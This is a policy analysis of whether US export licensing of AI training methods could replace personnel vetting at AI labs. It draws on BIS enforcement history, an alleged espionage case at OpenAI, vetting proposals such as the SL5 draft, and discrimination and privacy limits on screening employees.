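An employer that applies for a license can still violate the rule if it doesn't cut off access while it waits. Intevac, a California equipment maker, learned that a Russian engineer on its staff needed a license to see technology under ECCN 3E001, an electronics entry, and applied for one. But it let him keep using files containing the technology while the application was pending. In 2014 it agreed to pay BIS $115,000 to settle this and a related charge.

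Such separation would be harder at an AI lab, where unpublished methods are likely to run through the shared code and most meetings.

#### The exemption in the 2022 chip controls

On October 7, 2022, BIS introduced broad controls on exporting advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The new license requirement, in § 742.6(a)(6) of the EAR, didn't apply to deemed exports. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor Advanced Computing* therefore told staff that they didn't need a license under it to show the technology to Chinese nationals in the United States. Older controls on electronics technology still applied to foreign employees, so chip companies still needed licenses in some cases.

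BIS made this choice after discussions with the National Security Council and with clearance from Defense, State and Energy. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS’ Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats from China’s Military-Civilian* (2024), officials told auditors they thought the security benefits of access to foreign talent outweighed the risk that Chinese employees would illegally pass technology to China. They also argued that companies have strong reasons to guard their secrets, because a leak could threaten their business or lead to prosecution.

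The inspector general didn't dispute the policy but worried about what was supposed to replace the licenses. In October 2023 it asked BIS to consider a plan for reducing the risk of leaks. BIS invited public comments on the exemption that month. Most commenters supported the exemption, saying that licensing would interfere with recruitment, remove experienced employees from their work and disrupt project planning. BIS kept it and said it did not intend to write the risk-reduction plan at that time.

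The inspector general pointed out that BIS had asked only whether to keep the exemption, not whether to address the leaks. The comments are decent evidence that licensing would be costly, but they are little help in judging whether the companies' own precautions work. BIS said companies limited access to their technology, vetted employees and had them sign nondisclosure agreements, but senior officials admitted that BIS had no program to assess those measures. In August 2024, BIS agreed with a recommendation to take proactive steps and said it would do more outreach to the affected companies.

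BIS's second round of chip controls, in October 2023, left the exemption in place. In 2024, BIS extended deemed export licensing to some newer chip technology, but with a general license for existing staff. The November 2026 rule on remote access is about hardware, a subject that would not require BIS to end the exemption. A company would still have to check the current wording of § 742.6 before relying on the exemption.

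This episode is the strongest precedent against licensing AI know-how. BIS was trying to stop China from making advanced chips, and it knew that Chinese engineers at US companies were learning how to make them. It still concluded that requiring licenses for those engineers would do more harm than good. Two years later, it made a similar choice for AI model weights when it exempted permanent employees from the requirement in 4E091. The government could argue that AI training methods are different because they are easier to use elsewhere. Someone who learns a chipmaking process still needs a factory full of equipment, much of it also under export control, while someone who learns a training method needs chips, which China has, though in smaller numbers. That argument is reasonable, but officials would have to explain why the benefits of foreign talent count for less in AI, where US labs depend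 heavily on it.

### How violations come to light

The Commerce Department rarely penalizes companies for releasing controlled technology to their foreign employees. Over the six fiscal years that GAO studied, the department fined 14 companies a total of about $2.3 million for releases to nationals of 25 countries. The largest fine was $560,000. In criminal cases, one company and two individuals also lost their export privileges for 20 years. Of the 16 investigations that ended in penalties, nine involved nationals of one country.

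The best-known case arose under the State Department's arms rules. J. Reece Roth, a retired professor at the University of Tennessee, was working on an Air Force project that used plasma devices to control the flight of drones. He let two graduate students, one Chinese and one Iranian, take part in the research. In 2006 the university's export control officer warned him that the work was probably controlled, and he traveled to China soon afterward with some of the project's documents. A jury convicted him in 2008, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Roth* (2011).

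Unlike most deemed exports, Roth's case involved military work, a contract that put him on notice, and a university employee whose job was to ask about export controls. The warning made it much easier to prove that he had acted willfully. A conversation about a listed training method at a private lab might leave no such evidence.

BIS's biggest recent cases all involve products leaving a company. Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over chipmaking equipment, and Cadence Design Systems faced a $95 million BIS penalty for exporting chip design software and hardware. Robert Bosch paid about $36 million over sensors and software that went to Huawei. Miller & Chevalier's review of enforcement through June 2026 describes all three cases but none about foreign staff. Investigators can trace shipments through invoices, customs records and customers, so this pattern may reflect how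 easy such violations are to find more than how common they are.

### What the low numbers mean

The comparison of visas and licenses doesn't show whether employers are complying well, the controls cover very little, or companies are releasing listed technology without telling anyone. If 0.3% of the 1.05 million people in GAO's comparison needed a license, employers licensed nearly all of them. If 1% did, about 10,500 people needed a license and seven in ten didn't get one. GAO recommended that Commerce find out how many visa holders should have had licenses, and Commerce agreed, but without that number nobody can calculate a compliance rate.

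Narrow controls probably explain most of the low count. The control list leaves out most commercial technology, published work and fundamental research are exempt, and BIS's reading of "use" excludes a lot of day-to-day work with controlled equipment. The wide gap between the two largest nationalities also suggests that the count depends on the reach of the license requirements. Unreported releases surely happen too, most likely at smaller companies that don't know about the rule. Good compliance is the explanation with the weakest support, because the evidence for it is mainly employers' incentives and the small number of penalties, and Commerce barely looked for violations for long periods.

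Refusals are rare, but licensing may still prevent leaks by deterring companies from proposing risky people and by setting conditions that limit what a licensed engineer learns. The audits didn't measure how many leaks the system prevented, so it's unclear whether it prevented any.

For AI, the low count would be a poor guide to the workload, because it reflects controls that most foreign engineers never run into.

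## Could licensing replace personnel vetting?

US labs would still need to vet their own staff if BIS required licenses for AI training methods. Under licensing, the government would review many of the labs' foreign researchers, with criminal penalties and a search of government records that no lab can supply on its own. But licensing would not cover citizens or green card holders, and the government would learn fairly little about the people it did review.

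The argument for relying on licensing instead of vetting has four premises:

1. The people who pose the risk are mostly foreign persons, as the law defines them.
2. License review identifies the risky ones.
3. A license limits what a person can pass on after gaining access.
4. The duty to keep unlicensed people out binds labs more firmly than voluntary screening does.

The argument depends on all four. Strict enforcement, for example, helps little if the law exempts many of the people who might leak a secret.

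### What licensing would add

Under the Export Control Reform Act, someone who willfully violates the EAR can face up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Stealing trade secrets is already a crime, with up to 15 years in prison if the thief means to benefit a foreign government, and that law applies to citizens too. Licensing also gives the employer a duty that applies before anything leaks. If a manager explains a listed method to a foreign researcher without the required license, the lab has broken the law even if nobody steals anything and the researcher never passes it on.

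BIS also has forms, deadlines and reviewers in place, whereas a new agency to investigate AI researchers would need money, investigators and probably an act of Congress.

Licensing might help a lab most by adding a check against government records. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors, before its stock market listing in November 2026, that it expects people to keep applying for jobs under false identities. A lab can check documents and call references, but the government can compare an applicant's passport with years of visa records and with intelligence reports. But this check only covers applicants who admit to being foreign. A lab wouldn't apply for a deemed export license for an impostor who claims to be American, so BIS would never see the file.

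#### People who can't hold a security clearance

Licensing also covers people whom the government's main vetting system, the security clearance, mostly excludes. A clearance allows someone to see classified information, and ordinarily only US citizens can hold one, which rules out green card holders.

The exception for non-citizens is a limited access authorization, which lets a person see specified classified information for a particular project. Under Executive Order 12968, an agency needs a compelling reason to grant this access, and the person needs special expertise. The person may see only information that the United States could release to their country of citizenship, and the government must be able to investigate the previous ten years of their life. For contractors, the industrial security rules in 32 CFR Part 117 also require that the skill be urgently needed for a specific government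 contract and that no suitable US citizen be readily available. The authorization never covers Top Secret information.

It would be almost useless for Lin, the invented Chinese researcher whose license application appeared earlier. The United States shares very little classified information with China, and American investigators would struggle to check her years in Beijing. It also wouldn't apply to a lab's training methods, which are trade secrets, not classified information. An export license, however, covers unclassified technology and people of any nationality. Licensing could therefore give a lab a formal government decision about a foreign researcher's access, which the lab can't otherwise get.

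This is a real advantage over the clearance system. It's a smaller advantage over a lab's own vetting, which has no citizenship requirement either.

### Are the risky people mostly foreign persons?

In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with trying to record conversations at the company's San Francisco offices. The charge is unproven. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Meetings there often covered unpublished research. Alfozan had no authority to attend them, but security cameras had shown him near the room on several dates.

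*An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alfozan, whom the department's announcement calls a Saudi national, had a green card and had lived in the United States for more than a decade when OpenAI hired him. He was therefore not a foreign person under the EAR. OpenAI could have taught him all of its training methods without a license, even if every one had been on the control list. A BIS license requirement limited to nationals of arms-embargoed countries, such as China and Russia, wouldn't have covered a Saudi engineer on a temporary visa either.

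One case can't show how the risk divides between groups. Suppose a share $q$ of a lab's technical staff are foreign persons, and each of them is $r$ times as likely to leak secrets as a citizen or green card holder. The share of the total risk that comes from foreign persons is then

$$s = \frac{qr}{qr + (1 - q)}.$$

If 30% of the staff are foreign persons and they are, on average, as risky as other staff, they account for 30% of the risk. If they are $r$ times as risky, they account for most of it only when $r$ is above about 2.3, and for 68% when $r$ is 5.

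Neither $q$ nor $r$ is public. The best-known figure on foreign talent is CSET's estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. That group includes naturalized citizens, green card holders and some Americans who studied in other countries, so $q$ is lower, perhaps by a lot.

But the formula also suggests that this premise matters less than it seems. Even if foreign persons were five times as risky, about a third of the risk would come from people who never need a license, and a lab that replaced vetting with licensing would not be screening them.

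Licensing also misses a larger share of a workforce as more of its engineers get green cards. Dwoskin and colleagues report that Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, called in April 2026 for an "accelerated pathway to citizenship" for foreign AI workers. There are good reasons to want that, but the deemed export rule would stop applying to those workers sooner.

### Does license review identify them?

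Prosecutors later alleged that Alfozan exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). When this person asked when he would leave OpenAI, he allegedly replied that he was waiting for his stock to vest. Investigators also say they found a note called "Riyadh tasks" that included finding his wife a job, and that he had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for October 12. Federal agents arrested him on October 9.

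Very little of this would have appeared in a license file or in the employer's yearly reports. Alfozan had an excellent resume, with a degree from MIT and a previous job at Meta. A careful reviewer might have asked about his part-time role as a partner in a venture capital fund for Middle Eastern technology.

Vetting is at least designed to find such things. An investigator asks about foreign contacts, outside income and plans to move abroad, then checks the answers with people who know the applicant. It might not have worked here, because an applicant can lie about contacts and a private investigator can't read WhatsApp messages. OpenAI caught the problem by finding the device about two days after someone installed it, and then referred the case to the FBI, so the case supports searching conference rooms more than it supports background checks.

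The government's own vetting has failed badly too. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer with a clearance, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985 because he needed money. He passed two polygraph tests before his arrest in 1994.

Vetting can also flag more innocent people than spies, because spies are rare. Suppose 5 of a lab's 1,000 employees would pass secrets to a rival. If vetting flagged three of them and 2% of everyone else, about 20 of the 23 flagged employees would be innocent. A lab can handle that if a flag leads to a conversation or a second look, but not if every flag leads to dismissal.

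Personnel vetting is a weak tool, but licensing review is mostly misdirected. BIS could improve its review by asking every applicant about family and financial ties. It already examines these ties when a person's national status is uncertain, and nothing obvious prevents it from doing so in every case. But BIS would then be vetting people itself, and it would vet only those who needed a license.

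### Does a license limit what someone can pass on?

A license limits what a person learns, and therefore what they can leak. For instance, if a condition keeps Lin away from the lab's data recipe, she can't take it to her next employer.

Labs don't need a license to impose the same limits on everyone, including citizens. Constantin, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Meta's Superintelligence Lab works in a building that other staff can't enter, and that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

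Once Lin knows the method, no government can take that knowledge back, and the lab and BIS have only her written promise not to pass it on without authorization.

#### Remembered technology abroad

Suppose Lin leaves after two years and joins a lab in Beijing, taking no files. The EAR cover US-origin technology wherever it is, so the method remains controlled as long as it stays on the list and nobody publishes it. If she explains it to her new colleagues from memory, she releases it to foreign persons in China and needs a license, just as she would if she emailed them a document.

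The new lab's own work could also come under US rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security treats foreign technology as subject to the EAR if it contains more than a minimal share of US-origin technology. For a physical product, that share is usually calculated from prices. It's hard to see how anyone would calculate it for a training recipe that combines one American idea with fifty Chinese ones.

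The rules are less clear if Lin uses the method without explaining it. She might choose the right settings for a training run because she remembers what worked in San Francisco, but not tell her colleagues why she chose them. Until 2016, the EAR's definition of release included applying abroad knowledge or experience acquired in the United States. BIS dropped that wording when it revised its definitions that year. Under the current text, silent use doesn't seem to be a release, because Lin reveals nothing to anyone. BIS might argue that she exported the method by carrying it home in her head, but it had already licensed the release to her as an export to China.

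In practice Lin would find it hard to stay silent. Her colleagues would read her code and ask why she had chosen those settings. If she answered fully, she would be releasing the method.

Proving a violation would be much harder than defining one. Investigators would need evidence of what she said in a meeting in Beijing, and would have to rule out that her colleagues had found the method themselves. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so a prosecutor could do little unless she left China. BIS could put her new employer on the Entity List, which would hurt the company but wouldn't recover the secret.

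These restrictions on disclosure also apply to citizens and green card holders. An American who explains a listed method in Beijing needs a license, though nobody will have asked them for a written promise. Under § 744.6 of the EAR, BIS also requires citizens and green card holders to get a license to support certain activities abroad, even if they transfer no controlled technology. Since October 2022, these activities have included helping some Chinese factories make advanced chips. Because this kind of rule covers the work itself, it can limit people's use of remembered knowledge even when they disclose nothing.

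Vetting can't take knowledge back either. It is only an attempt to predict who will misuse it, and most people who change jobs don't intend to misuse it when they start.

### Does the duty bind labs more firmly?

Labs already vet their staff voluntarily. Anthropic told the *Financial Times* that it runs strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risks, and it has hired from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles, according to Constantin. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and a former FBI official runs its corporate security. These are serious efforts, but outsiders can't judge the quality of the vetting, and a lab can relax it when it needs to hire many people quickly.

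That is the best argument for a legal requirement. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) makes the related argument that Washington must treat the security of leading labs as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision.

A license requirement is more binding than a company policy, but it only requires a lab to keep unlicensed foreign persons away from listed technology. It doesn't require the lab to find out whom to trust. A lab could comply fully by checking passports and giving every citizen access on the first day. The control plan that BIS asks for wouldn't change this, since employers decide how thoroughly to screen. Enforcement has also been limited.

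The government can make vetting mandatory without tying it to nationality, as the AI Diffusion Rule would have done for some data centers. The value of having a legal requirement is therefore at least as good an argument for mandatory vetting as for licensing.

### Five people

The table compares licensing and personnel vetting for five researchers. Its assumptions are that BIS has put a training method in the temporary class 0E521, which requires a license for every country except Canada, and that the lab vets everyone who works on the method.

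| Researcher | Licensing | Vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen on a visa, no troubling ties | An application, a wait and perhaps a refusal | Probably approval, though records in China are hard to check |
| Green card holder under pressure through relatives | No review | May reveal the relatives, and the pressure if the person reports it |
| US citizen in debt | No review | Can reveal the debt, if the lab may lawfully check |
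| French researcher leaving for a lab abroad | A license to learn the method and another to explain it abroad | Little to find |
| Engineer who talks freely with friends at rival firms | A violation only if a listener is an unlicensed foreign person | References may mention it, and monitoring rarely catches it |

In this example, licensing puts the heaviest burden on the Chinese citizen, who is no threat, and does nothing about the two people a foreign intelligence service would most want to recruit.

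The green card holder is also a difficult case for vetting. Suppose an official in China visits his parents two years after he joins the lab. His background check couldn't have predicted the visit, so the lab will probably learn of it only if he reports it. He is much more likely to do so if he expects help than if he expects to lose his job. If a vetting program counts every foreign contact against people, they will learn to hide the contacts that matter most.

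Licensing works best in the case of the French researcher, who has accepted a good job offer in Paris. A background check would find nothing, because she isn't a spy and has no debts, but under a license requirement she knows in advance that she needs permission to explain the method to her new team. How much this helps depends on the entry that covers the method. If BIS later moved the method to an ordinary entry that required no license for France, she could explain it freely to French colleagues. She would still need to be careful about sharing it with a Chinese colleague in the same Paris office, because that would count as sending it to China.

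The talkative engineer shows how poorly an export rule fits ordinary leaks between companies. He might describe the method over dinner in San Francisco to an American, a Canadian and a German who work for three different rivals. If the German is on an H-1B visa, telling her without a license is a violation. Telling the American is not an export, and telling the Canadian needs no license under this entry. All three rivals would learn the method, and his confidentiality agreement covers all three disclosures, so the lab would do better to enforce that agreement and train its staff to be discreet.

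### The case for limits based on nationality

Some people want to go beyond licensing and bar foreign nationals from leading AI work altogether. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Just Security, July 2026) cites a report by The Information that Trump administration officials had floated barring foreign employees from the labs' most advanced models. Industry objections kept the idea out of a June executive order. Advocacy groups have since pressed the case publicly, arguing that foreign nationals at companies such as OpenAI and Google are a security threat and that a lack of federal oversight leaves trade secrets exposed (Casiano, 2026, *Unvetted foreign workers at AI firms raise national security alarms, advocates warn*).

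The best argument for licensing is that a researcher who intends no harm today may later be coerced into sharing what they know. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges Chinese citizens and organizations to support the state's intelligence work, and officials can put pressure on a researcher through parents, property and career prospects there. Vetting can't rule this out, because the pressure may not have started yet and the relevant records are in China. If AI know-how is as valuable as the labs' own secrecy suggests, and nobody can undo a leak, it might be better to accept some unfairness in licensing than to rely on vetting interviews.

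This argument is right about the limits of vetting, but it doesn't support the deemed export rule as it stands. A Chinese citizen with a green card has the same obligations under Chinese law as any other Chinese citizen, yet the rule exempts green card holders. A naturalized American may still have parents in China. To apply the argument consistently, the government would have to restrict people by family ties, including many US citizens, and it would then have to vet each person to identify those ties.

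A nationality ban also makes sense only if the researchers it excludes would do less harm elsewhere. Some would go to labs in China or to other foreign competitors, taking their skills and what they had already learned. The administration seems divided on this. *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (Graham, 2026) reports that a White House science strategy from August 2026 favors attracting and keeping top global talent in fields critical to national security. That is a change from the previous year's National Security Strategy, which said that global talent undercuts American workers.

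Nationality is still useful information, but it is a mistake to let it decide the outcome of vetting on its own. An investigator can reasonably ask a Chinese citizen more questions about contacts in China, and trust the answers less when nobody can check them.

### Vetting inside a licensing system

In Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Khawam and Schnabel treat vetting as part of export compliance. They argue that each lab should have a technology control plan centered on vetting, and that the depth of the vetting should depend on the harm a person's access could do. Most employees would need only an immigration status check and a search of government watch lists. People who query unreleased models, or test whether they can help with weapons and cyberattacks, would also face a review of their foreign contacts. The few who could move model weights or switch off a model's safeguards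 would fill in a detailed questionnaire and remain under continuous vetting for foreign influence, financial vulnerability and other criteria adapted from government clearances.

They draw on § 126.18 of the State Department's arms rules, under which nationality alone doesn't bar a person from access. In some cases, the employer can rely on a security clearance from the host government or screen the employee for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, continuing contact with their agents or business ties. So export law has a precedent for vetting that partly replaces a license, which is the reverse of the substitution this section considers.

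Licenses would remain for the cases that vetting can't settle. Existing exceptions let labs release some controlled technology to nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Under the arms rules, the policy is to deny licenses for them. Khawam and Schnabel accept that labs may have to keep Chinese researchers out of work designed to draw weapons information from a model, while letting them use the models in other ways.

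This proposal is more sensible than licensing or a ban alone, but it would leave some AI know-how unprotected. It covers foreign employees because only they create deemed exports. A lab that vetted staff purely to satisfy export law would have no reason to look at a US citizen in debt. The proposal's tiers also depend mainly on what people can do with a model, so a researcher who knows the data recipe but never handles the weights might get only the lightest check. To protect methods, a lab would have to apply the tiers to everyone and rank people by what they know as well as by the systems they can access.

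#### The SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a nonprofit task force, contains the most detailed public plan for vetting at AI labs. "SL5" stands for Security Level 5, which is meant to withstand the most capable states. Security staff from several labs contributed, but according to the draft, they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

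The draft assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels. Vetting and obligations increase with the level:

| Level | Vetting | Obligations added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Background questionnaire, criminal checks and account audits | Confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring |
| 3 | More thorough checks | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Interviews with the employee and with references | Notice of travel, two-person approval for critical actions |
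| 5 | The same interviews, with intensive monitoring | Special rules for custodians of model weights, restrictions after leaving |

The questionnaire is a "Private SF-86", modeled on the form for government clearance applicants, but labs can check the answers only against sources a private company may lawfully use. Labs would repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

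These requirements address weaknesses in license review. The levels depend on a person's access rather than citizenship, so the citizen in debt and the green card holder would both go through the process. Reporting foreign contacts could reveal pressure on relatives between screenings, which BIS's annual question about visa status would not. The restrictions that apply after someone leaves could even cover the French researcher, although the draft reserves them for the top level.

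That level is designed for people who look after model weights. The draft lists research that would help an adversary build comparable models as an asset to protect, but it sets sensitivity levels by access to models and critical infrastructure. A scientist who knows the lab's whole training recipe could therefore rank below an engineer who maintains the servers. A lab that adopted the standard to protect its know-how might want to rank some researchers higher.

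Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that private vetting is inherently limited, and they leave open whether it can ever be enough against a determined state. Labs may need government help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers.

#### The promise of government help

In June 2026, about a week before Commerce sent its letter to Anthropic, the president signed a memorandum that offered some of this help. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced AI technologies. These partnerships "may include" shared threat intelligence, joint security exercises and help with personnel vetting, so the agencies can leave vetting out. The law firm Crowell's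 *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* describes the effort as voluntary, which means a lab can decline the help.

If the government did offer vetting, it could draw on government records, which are the main advantage license review has over private vetting. It could also cover citizens and green card holders. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government could withhold sensitive intelligence and send the lab only a recommendation about a person's access. That would protect sources, but an employee who lost access because of a secret file would find it very hard to correct a mistake.

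The 120 days ran out in early October, within about a week of the arrest at OpenAI. There appears to be no public account of agencies doing any vetting for a lab under the memorandum, which could mean none has happened or both sides are keeping it quiet. In the Justice Department's announcement of the arrest, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, praised the president's creation of a "Super Intelligence Force" but didn't connect it with vetting.

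The memorandum doesn't link the help to export licensing either. Commerce, which issues the licenses, isn't among the departments it addresses. The Pentagon and the Energy Department would take part in the vetting and also review license applications, so they could use what they learned from vetting Lin when they considered her license, but the memorandum doesn't require them to.

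## Limits from discrimination, privacy and free speech law

To get export licenses for its staff or vet them, a lab must learn facts about them that other laws restrict it from asking about or acting on. Export rules require an employer to find out which workers are foreign persons and which country each counts as coming from. Federal employment law protects many people from being turned away because of their citizenship or national origin, and California law lets applicants see many of the background reports that employers buy about them. If BIS also required a license to explain a training method, researchers could object that the government was licensing speech.

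### Whom the discrimination law protects

The main federal limit is 8 U.S.C. 1324b, part of the Immigration and Nationality Act. It covers hiring and firing by employers with more than three employees (U.S. Code, *Title 8—Aliens and Nationality § 1324b*, 2020). It forbids national origin discrimination against anyone authorized to work, but forbids citizenship status discrimination only against a "protected individual", meaning a US citizen or national, a refugee, a person with asylum or, in most cases, a green card holder. National origin claims against employers with 15 or more staff instead go to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, according to the Justice Department's *Best Practices for Recruiting and Hiring Workers*.

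The EAR use this list of protected individuals in their own definition of a foreign person, so nearly everyone exempt from deemed export licensing is also protected against citizenship discrimination. The exception is green card holders who don't apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible, usually after five years. They lose that protection but remain exempt from licensing. China and India don't allow dual citizenship, which gives engineers from those countries a strong reason to delay applying.

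| Worker | Exempt from the deemed export rule? | Protected against citizenship discrimination under § 1324b? |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen | Yes | Yes |
| Refugee or person with asylum | Yes | Yes |
| Green card holder, not yet eligible for citizenship | Yes | Yes |
| Green card holder, eligible for years but never applied | Yes | No |
| Worker on an H-1B visa | No | No |

Section 1324b therefore doesn't protect the people who may need a license against citizenship discrimination. A lab could reject Lin, the hypothetical Chinese researcher, because she holds a temporary visa without violating that part of the statute. But it couldn't reject her because of her Chinese origin, and the two reasons are hard to separate if the lab hires French citizens on the same visa. Several federal courts have also read an older civil rights law, 42 U.S.C. § 1981, to bar private employers from rejecting people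 for not being citizens, so Lin might have a claim whichever reason the lab had.

### General Motors and SpaceX

Section 1324b allows citizenship discrimination when another law or a government contract requires it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* confirm that the EAR do not regulate employment, so they do not meet this exception, though some employers have assumed that export rules do. An employer may therefore need to know someone's status to decide on access, but usually can't use it to decide whom to hire.

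The Justice Department found that, until at least September 2021, General Motors required green card holders to show an unexpired foreign passport as a condition of employment. The passports served no export-control purpose, because green card holders are exempt from deemed export licensing. For almost two years, the company also combined its export check with Form I-9, which every US employer uses to confirm that a new hire may work. In April 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000, separate the two processes and stop demanding the passports.

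In an August 2023 complaint, the Justice Department alleged that from at least September 2018 to May 2022, SpaceX discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying for jobs and refused to hire or consider them. The jobs included cooks, baristas and dishwashers as well as rocket engineers. SpaceX had said in job postings and public statements that under export law it could hire only citizens and green card holders. But refugees and people with asylum are also exempt from deemed export licensing, so export law gave SpaceX no reason to treat them differently.

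SpaceX denied wrongdoing, according to Axios' *DOJ moves to drop discrimination suit against Musk's SpaceX* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Suit Over Alleged SpaceX Immigrant Hiring Bias Dropped* (2025) reports that SpaceX sued in a Texas federal court and won an injunction in November 2023 by arguing that the system of administrative judges hearing the case was likely unconstitutional. In February 2025, under a new administration, the Justice Department dropped the case "with prejudice", so it can't bring the same claim again. OCAHO's *Order Confirming Dismissal* (2025), from the department's tribunal for these disputes, notes that SpaceX had not yet answered the complaint. Nobody ruled on whether SpaceX's hiring was lawful, so other employers can't treat the dismissal as approval.

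### What the government enforces now

The Justice Department now concentrates on employers that prefer visa holders to US workers. In August 2026 OpenAI and its subsidiary Statsig agreed to pay $3.2 million, with $1.2 million in penalties and $2 million for a back pay fund. The dispute was over the recruitment an employer must do before sponsoring a foreign worker for a green card, to show that it can't find a qualified US worker. According to the Justice Department's *Civil Rights Division Secures Settlement with OpenAI for Discriminating Against U.S. Workers*, OpenAI left these jobs off its public website, required paper applications by mail and advertised on the radio late at night. The case involved fewer than ten positions. In the *Settlement Agreement*, OpenAI denied the allegations but agreed to three years of monitoring of its recruitment.

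That was the thirteenth such settlement since the department relaunched its program in 2025. Budd (2026) reports in *Delivery Company Pays $5M to Settle Immigration Case* that the fifteenth came in October, when Instacart agreed to pay $5 million over similar practices. These cases matter for export compliance because a green card ends the need for a deemed export license. If BIS added training methods to its control list, labs would have a new reason to sponsor researchers for green cards, through the process that the department is watching most closely.

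A lab that instead favored citizens would probably attract less official attention today, but a rejected applicant would still have 180 days to file a charge with the Justice Department. If the department doesn't bring a case within 120 days, the applicant can take a claim of intentional discrimination to an administrative judge. The department's *Employer Information* page still listed its guidance on export controls in January 2026, after the SpaceX case had ended.

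The law on job advertisements is less settled. In August 2026 an administrative judge dismissed a complaint against Boston Consulting Group over a job board for H-1B holders, and the attorney general let the decision stand, according to INDIA New England News' *US Justice Department Lets Ruling Stand on H-1B-Only Job Advertisements* (2026). The judge held that a discriminatory advertisement isn't a violation by itself, though it can be evidence of discriminatory hiring. A lab would be unwise to rely on the ruling, because the Justice Department tells employers that phrases such as "Only U.S. Citizens" and "H-1Bs Only" break the law unless a legal requirement justifies them. The department has also announced a settlement with a company whose AI tool wrote advertisements limited to visa holders.

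### Hiring first, checking export status afterwards

The main official advice is the Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024), a fact sheet first issued with the General Motors settlement. It advises employers to check export status only for workers whose jobs involve controlled items, to tell those workers why, and to keep the check separate from Form I-9.

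Suppose BIS has listed one of a lab's training methods, and the lab wants to hire a researcher to work on it and a designer for its website. Before advertising, the lab works out that only the researcher needs access to the method. Neither advertisement should mention citizenship. Even "citizens and green card holders only" would be a mistake, because it excludes refugees and people granted asylum, as SpaceX allegedly did. Interviewers can ask whether applicants may work in the United States and whether they will need a visa, as long as they ask every applicant.

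The lab then chooses whom to hire. The fact sheet doesn't specify whether the export check should come before or after this decision, but afterwards is safer, because a manager who doesn't know an applicant's citizenship can hardly be accused of acting on it.

New employees next complete Form I-9 and choose which of the accepted documents to show. A driver's license and a Social Security card are usually enough, and often reveal nothing about citizenship. If the lab insists on seeing a green card at this point "for export control", it repeats General Motors' mistake. Reed Smith's *U.S. export control requirements* (2023) advises employers to keep I-9 records entirely separate from export records.

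The lab gives the researcher a separate export form only after that, and the designer never fills one in. The form's first question should be whether she belongs to any exempt group. If she shows that she does, the lab can stop. Otherwise, it asks about her citizenships and permanent residencies and works out whether it needs a license.

When a candidate needs a visa, the lab has to certify its export position on the visa petition, so it has to do the export check before filing. It can still make the offer before doing the check.

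#### Where an AI lab could go wrong

If a listed method comes up in most team meetings, nearly every research job involves controlled technology, and the lab may have to check the citizenship or immigration status of almost all its research staff. The guidance allows this, but the lab has to ask everyone in those jobs, whatever their name or accent.

A lab with 90 minutes to comply with a sudden order, like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, might be tempted to search its I-9 files for foreign employees because those records are the easiest to reach. The fact sheet warns that employers should generally use those records only to check permission to work. The files would also be unreliable for this purpose, because many employees will have shown documents that don't reveal their status. A lab that expects such an order would do better to complete the separate checks in advance for staff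 whose jobs already involve controlled technology.

BIS might also refuse the license after the lab has hired someone. The EAR don't require the lab to dismiss that person, and the lab should first look for other work for them. If there is none, dismissing one person because the government refused the license is much easier to defend than a policy of never interviewing Chinese applicants.

Personnel vetting carries a similar risk. A lab that questions only its Chinese-born researchers about relatives abroad risks a national origin discrimination claim. It should ask everyone with the same access the same questions, which is also better for security.

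### Background checks in California

Most leading labs are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) governs many background checks that employers buy from outside firms. Khawam and Schnabel explain in Just Security that the employer must disclose in writing the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report.

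Giving the applicant a copy of the report causes little trouble when the firm is checking degrees and past jobs. But if the firm discovers that an applicant regularly meets a foreign intelligence officer, and the applicant is a spy, the copy shows both of them what the lab knows. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that ICRAA can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence at all, because companies shouldn't share a counterintelligence assessment with the candidate.

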